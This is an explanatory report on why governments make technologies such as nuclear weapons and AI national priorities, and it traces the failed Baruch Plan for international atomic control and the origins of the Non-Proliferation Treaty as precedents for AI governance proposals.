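# Why governments prioritise technologies of national importance, and which AI governance proposals they accept as a result

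## What makes a technology a national priority

A strategic technology is one that a government's top leadership takes responsibility for because markets and the armed forces alone would not secure the national interest in it. Governments fund, license and regulate thousands of technologies, and ministries and agencies handle nearly all of them. For the few that are strategic, presidents and prime ministers make the main decisions personally, spend more than private investors would, and bargain over the technology with rival states. Nuclear weapons and spaceflight had this status in the twentieth century, and artificial intelligence (AI) has it now.

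Officials have limited attention and resources, so only some problems reach any government's agenda, according to *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution. Prioritising a technology can make leaders less willing to restrict it, depending on why they chose it. A president who funds a technology to get ahead of a rival has a motive to refuse any rule that would hold their own side back. One who has come to fear an accident may want such a rule, provided the rival keeps it too.

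Traction measures how far a proposed rule has got with governments. It has four steps: officials discuss the proposal, governments or legislators negotiate its terms, they adopt it, and somebody enforces it. A mention in a minister's speech shows only that a proposal has reached the first step, though its supporters tend to count it as success. A treaty that forty states have ratified but nobody enforces has reached the third. Many proposals stall early. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can shift dramatically to a new problem, but policy may follow only when policymakers are both willing and able to solve it.

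### Importance, externality, nationalization

Officials have argued for decades about which goods are "strategic", mostly without a definition. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offered one in the form of a product:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is economic or military usefulness. Freight transport contributes more to growth than high-end fashion does.

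An externality is a cost or benefit that falls outside a transaction, so the people making the decision ignore it. A firm that pays for basic research captures only part of the gain, so it does too little research. Ding and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to armed services. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but shared nothing with the air force, so when British bombers arrived two days after the declaration of war, German radar detected them but no fighters took off.

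In this formula, nationalization means how much the externality helps or hurts one nation relative to its rivals. It does not refer to state ownership. A basic advance in medicine scores low because it soon benefits everybody, although a government may still have good reason to fund it.

Because the factors multiply, a score near zero on any one of them makes the overall score near zero. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can build or buy one, so there is no problem for a president to correct. A brewing technique with a steep learning curve might keep competitors out of the market for years, but it would not change the balance of power.

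Invented scores from 0 to 1 show the effect of multiplying the three factors. When Winston Churchill was deciding whether to convert the British navy's ships from coal to oil, oil might have scored 0.9 for importance, 0.8 for externality (no oil merchant bears the harm to the nation from a wartime cut-off) and 0.9 for nationalization (an enemy could lose nothing from the same cut-off). The product is about 0.65. Cotton for fashion houses might score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives 0.006, roughly a hundredth of the navy's result. If a hostile supplier singled out one country, cotton's nationalization score might rise to 1, but the product would still be only 0.02. Averaging the original scores instead would give cotton almost a quarter of the navy's result.

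Nobody has measured these factors on a real scale. Ding and Dafoe treat them as continuous and concede that the cut-offs are unclear, but in their examples they score each factor only as present or absent. They sort the examples by three "logics", which are different ways that private and national interests diverge.

In the cumulative logic, early leaders extend their lead because of long experience, economies of scale or high upfront costs. Chinese aircraft engine makers still lagged behind the top producers when Ding and Dafoe wrote, despite state support. The infrastructure logic covers technologies whose benefits spill over into the whole economy or the whole military. American railroads did this in the second half of the nineteenth century by transporting workers and food and enabling factories to grow. The dependency logic concerns supplies that an adversary could cut off. Chile produced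 almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War, and the British blockade stopped the shipments.

| Logic | Meets all three conditions | Important, but no externality | Important, with an externality that rivals share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Aircraft engines since 1945 | Steel since the 1990s | ITER, the 35-nation fusion project |
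| Infrastructure | Recombinant DNA since 1980 | Real estate | Publications in basic science |
| Dependency | Integrated circuits since 1980 | Wheat | Ozone |

Several logics can apply to the same asset, and they can conflict. Churchill's oil-fired ships would be faster and have a longer range, which would strengthen the whole military, but Britain would have to import the oil, whereas it mined its own coal.

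Ding and Dafoe think AI follows all three logics, with infrastructure the most important. Economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, can raise productivity in many industries after decades of diffusion and further invention. Because these gains are broad and slow, private investors capture too little of them. For the cumulative logic, Ding and Dafoe point to platforms such as Facebook and Amazon, where more users bring more data, which improves the models and attracts more users. They expect a military lead to last in complex autonomous weapon systems, but to be much weaker in applications that build on open civilian research, such as image recognition. They wrote before ChatGPT, and the cost of training the largest models has since become a clearer barrier to entry than user data.

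They argue that dependency had received a disproportionate share of attention. Their example is chipmaking equipment, a market in which American firms then held about a half share worldwide. Export controls (national rules that ban sales to foreign buyers or require a licence for them) would let the United States exploit China's dependence on that equipment. But American firms would lose their Chinese sales, and competitors in Europe and Japan could gain that revenue and the learning that comes with it.

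Each logic gives a government a reason to build, subsidise or protect a technology, or to deny it to rivals. None of the three logics covers accidents or harms that fall on all countries alike, and a harm that rivals share equally would score low on nationalization even if it were grave. So a leader who sees AI only in these terms has plenty of reasons to make it a priority and no obvious reason to accept a limit on it. This is an inference from the formula, which Ding and Dafoe built for a different purpose, but it suggests an obstacle that safety proposals face.

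### "Strategic" as a label

Ding and Dafoe call their theory diagnostic. It is advice on what leaders should treat as strategic, and leaders often prioritise other technologies. The most extreme example is nuclear weapons, which have received as much attention from leaders as almost any technology. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote that these weapons may score low on externality if states already take full account of everything at stake in them.

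American policy towards Japan in the 1980s and early 1990s offers more modest examples. The federal government repeatedly drew up lists of "critical technologies". From 1990 it relied mainly on a panel of 13 people from government and industry, which published no criteria for what "critical" meant. Industry figures showed an alarming high-tech trade deficit of $17 billion over 1985–1988, but they included goods such as scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead of whole industries, the deficit became a surplus of $3.5 billion. Meanwhile, the Pentagon overlooked the rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets. In 1988 the only firm making it announced that it was closing, and officials had to negotiate a rescue.

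Calling a technology "strategic" brings money and high-level attention, so interest groups and officials use the word broadly. Ding and Dafoe warn that targeted industrial policy invites wasteful rent-seeking, the pursuit of public money without any public gain. Official claims that a technology is vital to the nation are therefore weak evidence of why the government backs it. Budgets, private memoranda and the timing of decisions are better evidence.

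### How an issue reaches the leader

The standard account of how problems win official attention comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book on agenda-setting in the United States. He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, conditions compete for recognition as problems government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop proposals, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure groups and the national mood. A "policy window" opens, usually briefly, when the streams can be joined, and "policy entrepreneurs", who have invested years in a proposal, try to attach it to the problem of the moment.

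Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* states the idea in testable form: a change of agenda becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready to join and an entrepreneur pushes for the change. It also describes how the model changes outside the United States. Parties matter more in parliamentary systems. Autocracies respond to problems more selectively unless the ruler's survival is at stake. Specialists in autocracies shape proposals around what they expect the leader to approve.

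A policy window gets a proposal discussed, but the ministers or legislators who have taken it up must then find a majority to adopt it. They win votes through concessions and package deals, and this bargaining can weaken the proposal considerably or stop it altogether. Its progress at this stage depends on who can block it.

Policy windows often open after a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that pushes an issue to the top of the agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition by co-author Thomas Birkland. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must harm a particular place or group or reveal possible harm to it, and officials and the public must learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will have any effect.

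The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but many such focusing events have no effect on policy. School shootings get onto the political agenda but seldom change the law, because people are already divided on the issue and each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. COVID-19 dominated Congress's agenda but did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. An event's effect also depends a good deal on how prepared organised groups are to respond. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that these groups often work to expand or contain an issue after the event. An accident in a new industry may therefore do little to change policy if the industry is the only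 organised group.

The framing of a problem also affects which public concerns reach lawmakers. Schiff's 2024 study of social media and Congress, which Signé reviews, found that public attention to AI led lawmakers' attention only when people were discussing the economic side. Public discussion of AI ethics had no such influence, even while lawmakers themselves were paying more attention to ethics. These results concern what lawmakers talked about, not which laws passed.

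Few scholars have applied Kingdon's model to decisions that a handful of people take in secret, which is a weakness for this report's purposes. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 articles that used the model between 2014 and 2022. Almost two-thirds dealt with health, governance or the environment. Defence and technology fall somewhere in the last fifth, along with agriculture and emergency services.

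### Four explanations of state priority

The streams describe how an issue gets onto the government's agenda, but not why leaders care much more about some technologies than others. Scholars of nuclear weapons have debated that question the longest. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) contrasts the usual explanation, security, with two others: domestic politics, and norms, under which a weapon is a symbol of a modern state. Research on agendas suggests a fourth explanation, advocacy by experts.

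If security rivalry drives priority, a government should act soon after a rival does, its officials should focus on the rival in private papers before they do so in speeches, and its interest should fade with the threat. South Africa seems to fit this pattern well. It built six atomic weapons in the 1980s and destroyed them in 1991, after the danger of a Soviet-backed attack had gone. The broadest evidence comes from Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*, which tracks twenty major technologies, including railroads, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries and about 200 years. Countries adopted them faster when power in the international system was less concentrated and competition was therefore stiffer. This supports the view that rivalry makes governments keener on technology in general. However, Milner and Solstad explicitly leave aside why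 some technologies spread faster than others, so their result cannot explain why a leader singles one out.

A government that wants prestige would probably behave differently. It would prefer the most visible achievement to the most useful one, publicise it, care a great deal about being first, and lose interest once it had succeeded. It might also pursue a technology even if it faced no military threat. Prestige can also be a reason not to build a weapon, since in Sagan's norms model giving one up can be as good a symbol of a modern state as having one.

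Domestic interests include firms, armed services, agencies, parties and frightened voters. If these interests drive policy, money should follow contractors and constituencies, rules should spare the best-organised companies, and policy should change with the governing party even when the foreign threat stays the same. If public fear is the cause, public opinion should shift before ministers act. Lobbies can also keep a technology out. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Comin and Hobijn that the effect of lobbies amounts to half the observed variation in how technologies spread. But an industry can benefit from a policy without having brought it about. American toolmakers benefited when the US government negotiated limits on machine-tool imports in 1986, but Ding and Dafoe attribute the limits to national security concerns, because the industry consisted of many firms with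 little capacity to organise.

Expert advocacy is more likely to be the cause when warnings and draft proposals circulate well before officials show interest, officials then borrow the experts' wording, and a comparable technology without such advocates is ignored. In AI, expert advocacy is hard to separate from commercial interest. Khanal and colleagues, whose 2025 article Signé summarises, describe the large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that promote some problems over others, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. When a company's scientist briefs a minister, the best way to tell expert advocacy from commercial interest may be to ask whether following the advice would cost the company anything.

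Scholars disagree about how far these explanations compete. Sagan thinks each of his models explains some cases well and others badly, and the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) cites Ukraine and Egypt as states in dangerous neighbourhoods that never sought the bomb or stopped seeking it. Farago (2025) replies in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* that domestic politics and norms do matter, but that security considerations shape both. He may be right about many cases, but a reader who can "re-evaluate" threats afterwards can find a security motive behind almost any decision, including a decision to disarm. The security explanation is useful only when someone could have predicted the decision from the threat as officials saw it at the time.

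The explanations can also apply to different stages of one decision. A scientist may tell the president about a technology, and fear of a rival may be why the president listens. An industry may then keep the programme going for years after the fear has passed.

### Questions to put to each case

Four questions make cases as different as a bomb, a moon landing and a language model comparable.

An explanation of what brought a technology to a leader's attention should distinguish who raised it from why, and rely on what officials wrote before the decision.

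How easily a government can restrict a technology depends partly on who controls it. A state that owns every reactor or rocket can restrict itself by issuing an order. Where private firms own the technology, the government has to regulate them first, and those firms can lobby against the rules.

A proposal for "international control" might mean a shared laboratory, a ban on one kind of test or a promise to exchange information, and governments that reject a shared laboratory may still agree to exchange information. A record of such a proposal should therefore state the specific commitment and how far it advanced.

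A rule that forbids something nobody planned to do is easy to adopt, so its adoption reveals little about how much a government would give up for safety. Rules that would have deprived a leading state of its lead, or a powerful firm of its market, are a harder test of what a government would give up.

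## The atomic bomb and the failed plan for international control, 1939–1949

The United States built the first atomic bombs in secret, dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and ten months later offered to give the weapons up on certain conditions. Under this offer, known as the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled the world's uranium and the plants that turn it into bomb material. The Soviet Union refused, proposed an immediate ban on the weapons instead, and tested its own bomb in August 1949. Some people who want international limits on AI now cite the plan as a model. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) review the plan's history with AI in mind and describe it as a rare case in which influential people in a state with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

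### From a letter to an industry

Scientists told President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, and he listened because he feared Germany. German chemists had split the uranium atom at the end of 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to America, worried that Germany would turn the discovery into a weapon, and in August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to the president. Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and noted that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had seized. He doubted that an aircraft could lift such a bomb but thought a ship could carry one into a port. Roosevelt received the letter in October, after war had broken out in Europe, and appointed a committee. Its first grant was $6,000 for experiments with graphite and uranium.

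The grant was small because nobody had yet shown that a bomb was practical. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb using only uranium-235 would need pounds of it, rather than the tons of uranium that earlier guesses had suggested. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and splits far more readily than the rest. The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check the idea. The committee reported in July 1941 that about 25 pounds would be enough and that the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research office, took the British findings to Roosevelt that October, two months before the United States entered the war, and Roosevelt told him to speed up the work. Britain had started first, but it had more pressing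 uses for its resources and eventually sent its scientists to join the American project as junior partners.

The US Army took over in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project. At its peak in 1944 it employed about 125,000 people, few of whom knew what they were making. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a total cost of $1.889 billion, or about $48 billion in 2011 dollars. Almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945, received a full briefing only after almost two weeks in office.

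Security rivalry explains the start of this programme well. Einstein's letter identified Germany as the rival, Roosevelt acted in secret and so can hardly have been seeking prestige, and there was no atomic industry to lobby him. But the government feared Germany both in 1940, when it spent $6,000 on research, and in 1942, when it funded an entire atomic industry. The biggest change between those years was in scientists' estimate of whether a bomb would work, though the war had also come much closer. Scientists therefore influenced the scale of the effort as well as its start.

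The United States carried on with the project after the German threat had passed because it had other uses for the bomb. The German programme never got far, and Germany surrendered two months before the first American test in July 1945. But the United States was still fighting Japan, and some of its leaders expected the weapon to help them against the Soviet Union. According to *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005), Secretary of State James Byrnes saw it as a trump card in meetings with Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov.

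### State ownership and secrecy become law

After the war Congress had to decide who would run the programme. The army backed a bill, introduced in October 1945, that would have given officers a strong role. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December that favoured civilian control. Most atomic scientists opposed the army's bill, although Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, supported it. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring strengthened the case for military control.

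Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, a compromise, on 1 August 1946. Five civilian commissioners would run the programme, and a committee of military officers would advise them. Their agency, the US Atomic Energy Commission, would own all the country's fissionable material (the uranium-235 and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that could make it. Private companies could work in the field only under contract or licence.

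The Act also made all data on designing atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power secret by default. This "restricted data" stayed secret unless the commissioners released it, even if a private scientist had made the discovery. Anyone who passed it on in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Officials could not exchange information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress declared that effective international controls were in place. Britain lost access to a project it had helped to start. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed to go on cooperating, but they had kept the agreement secret from most policymakers, including Truman, who ignored it when he found out.

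State ownership removed an obstacle that limits on a commercial technology usually face. No company had reactors or sales to defend, so a president who wanted to hand the plants to an international body needed to persuade Congress but not an industry. The Act also allowed a later international agreement to override its provisions if Congress approved the agreement. But the secrecy rules made international control harder, because an international authority would have needed American information early, and the law now left much of its release to Congress, whose members had been reading about spies that spring.

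### The first proposals for control

Scientists began proposing international control while the bomb was still secret. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations before an arms race began. He mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether he was a security risk, although Bohr left their meeting thinking he had made an impression. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". In September Bush and his fellow science adviser James Conant argued that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They thought only an agreement to prevent secret research and surprise attacks could provide security, as the history *The Manhattan Project* recounts.

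Hiroshima made the private debate in these memoranda public. The bombing was an unusually clear focusing event, because most officials learned of the bomb on the same day as everybody else. Public opinion was mixed. In an October 1945 poll that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, 67 per cent of Americans wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per cent supported control through the United Nations Security Council. A month earlier, about 70 per cent had opposed sharing the secret of the bomb. Even so, domestic pressure led Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control before Byrnes had asked Moscow for anything in return.

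Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. When it did not, he took up a plan of Bush's under which countries would first exchange scientific information and then admit inspectors, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. He took a modified version to Moscow in December 1945, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, or UNAEC. Its instructions were to proceed by "separate stages", each of which should create enough confidence for the next, as the American delegate Bernard Baruch later reminded his colleagues in the speech published as *The Baruch Plan*. The Soviet Union had therefore accepted in principle that control would come in steps, but had not agreed to any particular order for them.

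In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to develop a plan for the United States, partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department and away from Congress. The committee asked five consultants to study the problem. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that built dams and sold electricity. Oppenheimer led the scientific work. The other three were executives from a telephone company, the chemical firm Monsanto and General Electric. After seven weeks of almost full-time work, the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

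### Why the consultants rejected a ban with inspectors

The consultants unanimously rejected outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check, which was the obvious approach and the one they had started with. The first part of the Acheson–Lilienthal report gives their reasons.

A country that wants nuclear power takes most of the steps it would need to take for a bomb. It mines uranium, then either enriches it (raises the share of uranium-235) or uses a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium. If governments may do all this as long as they promise not to build a bomb, inspectors have to find out what a plant's owners intend to do with its product. The agreement then depends on each government's good faith, which its rivals have good reason to doubt.

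Guarding against diversion at a single diffusion plant, a type of enrichment plant, would also take an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good physicists would want to spend their careers on police work, and without good physicists the inspectors would not recognise a new way of making bomb material. Finally, they expected suspicion to reinforce itself, because a government that thought its rivals were cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

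The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments and giving it to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and only it would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do everything else under licence, including medical research and running certain power reactors.

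Ownership would make verification, or checking that each party is keeping an agreement, much simpler. Nobody would need to prove what a uranium mine was for, because opening one would itself be a violation for anyone but the Authority, and a "red light" to other countries. The Authority would also do the most advanced work in the field, so it could recruit capable scientists and would know what to look for.

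The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that none could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory. This was protection against breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement and gaining an advantage before others can respond. Dispersal would give other countries a clear warning and some time, in the consultants' words, "to prepare for atomic warfare", but it could not prevent breakout.

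Part of the scheme depended on a doubtful technique. The consultants believed they could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, making the fuel unsuitable for bombs. They admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the process, and guessed that it would need two or three years to make a few weapons from the fuel of one large reactor. Other scientists soon objected. Within two weeks of publication, Groves had gathered a group of Manhattan Project scientists to assess how much safety denaturing offered, according to a Department of State press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative fix that history has not borne out.

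The consultants said much less about when the United States would give up its bombs. In the last part of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, on the transition, they assumed that the American monopoly would fade within five to twenty years anyway, and that international control would only hasten this. The United States would release information in stages, and Acheson's committee estimated that the first release might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year in a five-year programme. The committee, which included Groves, stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. If the arrangement broke down halfway, the United States would still have plants and stockpiles on its soil.

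### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's

Truman chose Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to represent the United States at the UNAEC, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and insisted on changes. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead", and presented his version.

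Baruch's plan kept the international authority but gave it less to own. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch wanted to leave mining and refining to private industry and have the authority run only the activities that threatened world security. His most controversial addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. No country could veto the punishment. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block the Council's decisions, and the Soviet Union depended on that power because the United States and its allies dominated the Council. Delegates received Baruch's speech warmly and then criticised it in private, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

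Baruch also made explicit an order of events that the consultants had left open. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how once a system of control was working and punishments were in place, according to the passage that Australia's foreign minister cabled to his prime minister (*312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). This timing hardened a position that the State Department already held, although accounts such as *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history for the Los Alamos laboratory, list it among Baruch's changes. Acheson's committee had already protected the American right to go on making bombs during the transition.

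Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only American ignorance of its research and ore to bargain with, and would have to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the argument over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and the Council's voting rules would hardly matter. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

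Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with his own proposal, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Countries would renounce atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violators, according to a newspaper summary, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Gromyko also proposed two committees, one to exchange scientific information and one to see that countries kept the agreement, but both would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

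| | Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | International authority | International authority, with mining and refining left to private firms | Each country |
| What happens to a violator | Other countries get early warning and decide what to do | Set punishments that no country can veto | Punishment under national law |
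| When the American bombs go | At a stage to be negotiated | After controls are working | Within three months |

The UNAEC adopted a report based on Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). The vote had little practical effect because the report went to the Security Council, where Gromyko could block it. Talks continued until June 1948, when the Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution endorsing the UNAEC's work. Fourteen months later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The United States then developed the far more powerful hydrogen bomb and tested it in 1952. Governments did create an International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, with powers to inspect and regulate, but they kept the plants under national control.

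Governments negotiated the plan but never adopted it. It still got further towards adoption than most radical proposals do. The United States had made it official policy, and most of the countries on the UNAEC had approved it.

### How firm was American support?

Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical schemes can win wide support when a technology seems dangerous enough, but that much of this support is tenuous or cynical. The American record supports this. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, for example, changed his position several times within a year. In December 1944 he wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its government in return for atomic information. By June 1945 he would have considered asking for a settlement in Eastern Europe, or international control itself, in return. In July he went back to demanding liberalisation, but in September, just before he retired, he dropped that condition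 and proposed a simple pact with Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that retirement may have made it easier for him to take the risk.

Other officials moved away from international control. Early in 1946 Truman was interested enough in it to have a proposal drawn up. Over the next few months the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran and put pressure on Turkey, the spy ring came to light, and the diplomat George Kennan sent a long and influential telegram from Moscow arguing that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. By the middle of the year Truman had lost interest, and his administration continued the talks mainly for propaganda. Even Oppenheimer had given up by 1947, when he asked Baruch's successor to withdraw the United States from the negotiations.

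Some of the plan's supporters had never wanted much more from it than popularity at home and the chance to blame Moscow if the talks failed. Baruch and his advisers thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no agreement to further concessions, since they expected failure to leave the United States ahead in atomic weapons for decades. Williams quotes Baruch as saying that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't".

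Secrecy contributed a lot to that confidence. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this estimate partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed already covered 97 per cent of world output, but he considered the effort too secret to explain. Bush, Conant and Szilard expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules stifled their objections, and Truman believed Groves. The cost of a bomb project should not have reassured anyone, because a rough calculation in Zaidi and Dafoe's study puts the damaged Soviet economy's output in 1946 at about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

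Secrecy misled the American military too. In January 1946 one group of war planners assumed they would have 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the United States had about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. Yet Groves had supported publishing an official account of the Manhattan Project in August 1945, partly to justify the project's cost, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation.

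It is less clear whether better information would have produced an agreement. An administration that expected a Soviet bomb by 1949 might have tried harder to reach an agreement, but it might also have attacked the Soviet Union. Generals including Henry Arnold and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviets from getting the bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe think alarming and credible intelligence about the Soviet programme could have strengthened the generals' case.

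Scientists strongly influenced the proposals but had far less influence over the decisions that followed. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants about atomic energy and wrote much of their report, but Truman disliked him from their first private meeting and later called him a "cry-baby scientist". The scientists were unhappy about Baruch's appointment and alarmed by the spy scare, but had no effective answer to either. The fight over the Atomic Energy Act also divided them and took up much of the time they might have given to international control.

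Policymaking was muddled throughout. Byrnes left powerful members of Congress out of his diplomacy in 1945, and they undermined it. Bush complained to Stimson that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". Truman gave control of the policy to Baruch to please Congress and soon regretted it. This muddle is well documented, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a tidier process would have led to an agreement.

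Zaidi and Dafoe's best-evidenced finding is that leaders' support for international control was fragile, and this fragility probably mattered most. Dated memoranda show that officials changed their minds as their view of the Soviet Union changed, and that the offer hardened as they did. As Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, there is much less evidence on the Soviet side. The history is also a single case.

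### Could better terms have worked?

Many historians attribute the failure to Soviet determination to build a bomb. Stalin committed fully to a bomb programme after Hiroshima, opposed foreign inspection and did not seem to fear an arms race. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. A diplomat's memory after so long is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

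Others blame the American terms. Oppenheimer, whom Summerscales quotes, called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", although in 1948 he wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation. Summerscales believes that Moscow had been cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, so Baruch's changes may have mattered. Both versions, however, would have required Stalin to let foreigners search his country for uranium while the United States still had bombs. The veto clause gave him a good public reason to refuse, but there is little sign that he would have accepted the plan without it.

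Both governments also faced what Zaidi and Dafoe call a transparency-security trade-off, in which inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would have given American planners a list of targets. The planners had so little intelligence that they struggled to choose what to bomb, and Soviet leaders had good reason to withhold such information because American generals were advocating a preventive attack.

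Openness carried risks for the United States too. It had sent most of its soldiers home after the war and did not think it could defend Europe against a Soviet invasion without the bomb. If it had fully disclosed its stockpile, Moscow would have learned that it had only a handful of bombs. A ban would have removed even those and left the larger Soviet army in place.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance between the two countries in both atomic and conventional forces. Of the three explanations, mutual distrust fits the record best, because it accounts for the conduct of both governments and does not depend on guesses about what Stalin might have accepted. The American terms made it easy for him to refuse. Even a more generous offer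 would have needed a sequence of steps that left neither country vulnerable, and nobody in 1946 had devised one.

Baruch and Gromyko presented their plans within a week of each other, both with the stated goal of a world in which no country owned atomic weapons. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs, whereas Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. A proposal for international ownership of an entire industry had reached Truman and Stalin, but neither would accept the risk of moving first.

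## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: why most states agreed not to build the bomb

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), five countries keep their nuclear weapons and every other member promises never to get any. The first governments signed it in July 1968, twenty-two years after the Baruch Plan, and it took effect in 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Members accepted inspections, which are much less than international ownership. Countries run their own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors, and inspectors check what happens to the material. The American consultants of 1946 had rejected almost exactly that arrangement because they thought countries could cheat too easily.

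### Atoms for Peace

The inspectors work for an agency that US President Eisenhower first proposed for another purpose. Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace*, told the UN General Assembly that knowledge of the bomb would eventually spread to other countries, "possibly all others". He suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and bomb material to an international agency, which would guard it and allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity. The first contributions would be small, but governments could start at once, "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that any attempt at worldwide inspection would cause.

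Fischer writes in *Looking back* that Eisenhower's chief aim was to reduce American and Soviet stocks of fissile material until neither country had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. He adds that when the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind was likely to be carried out soon.

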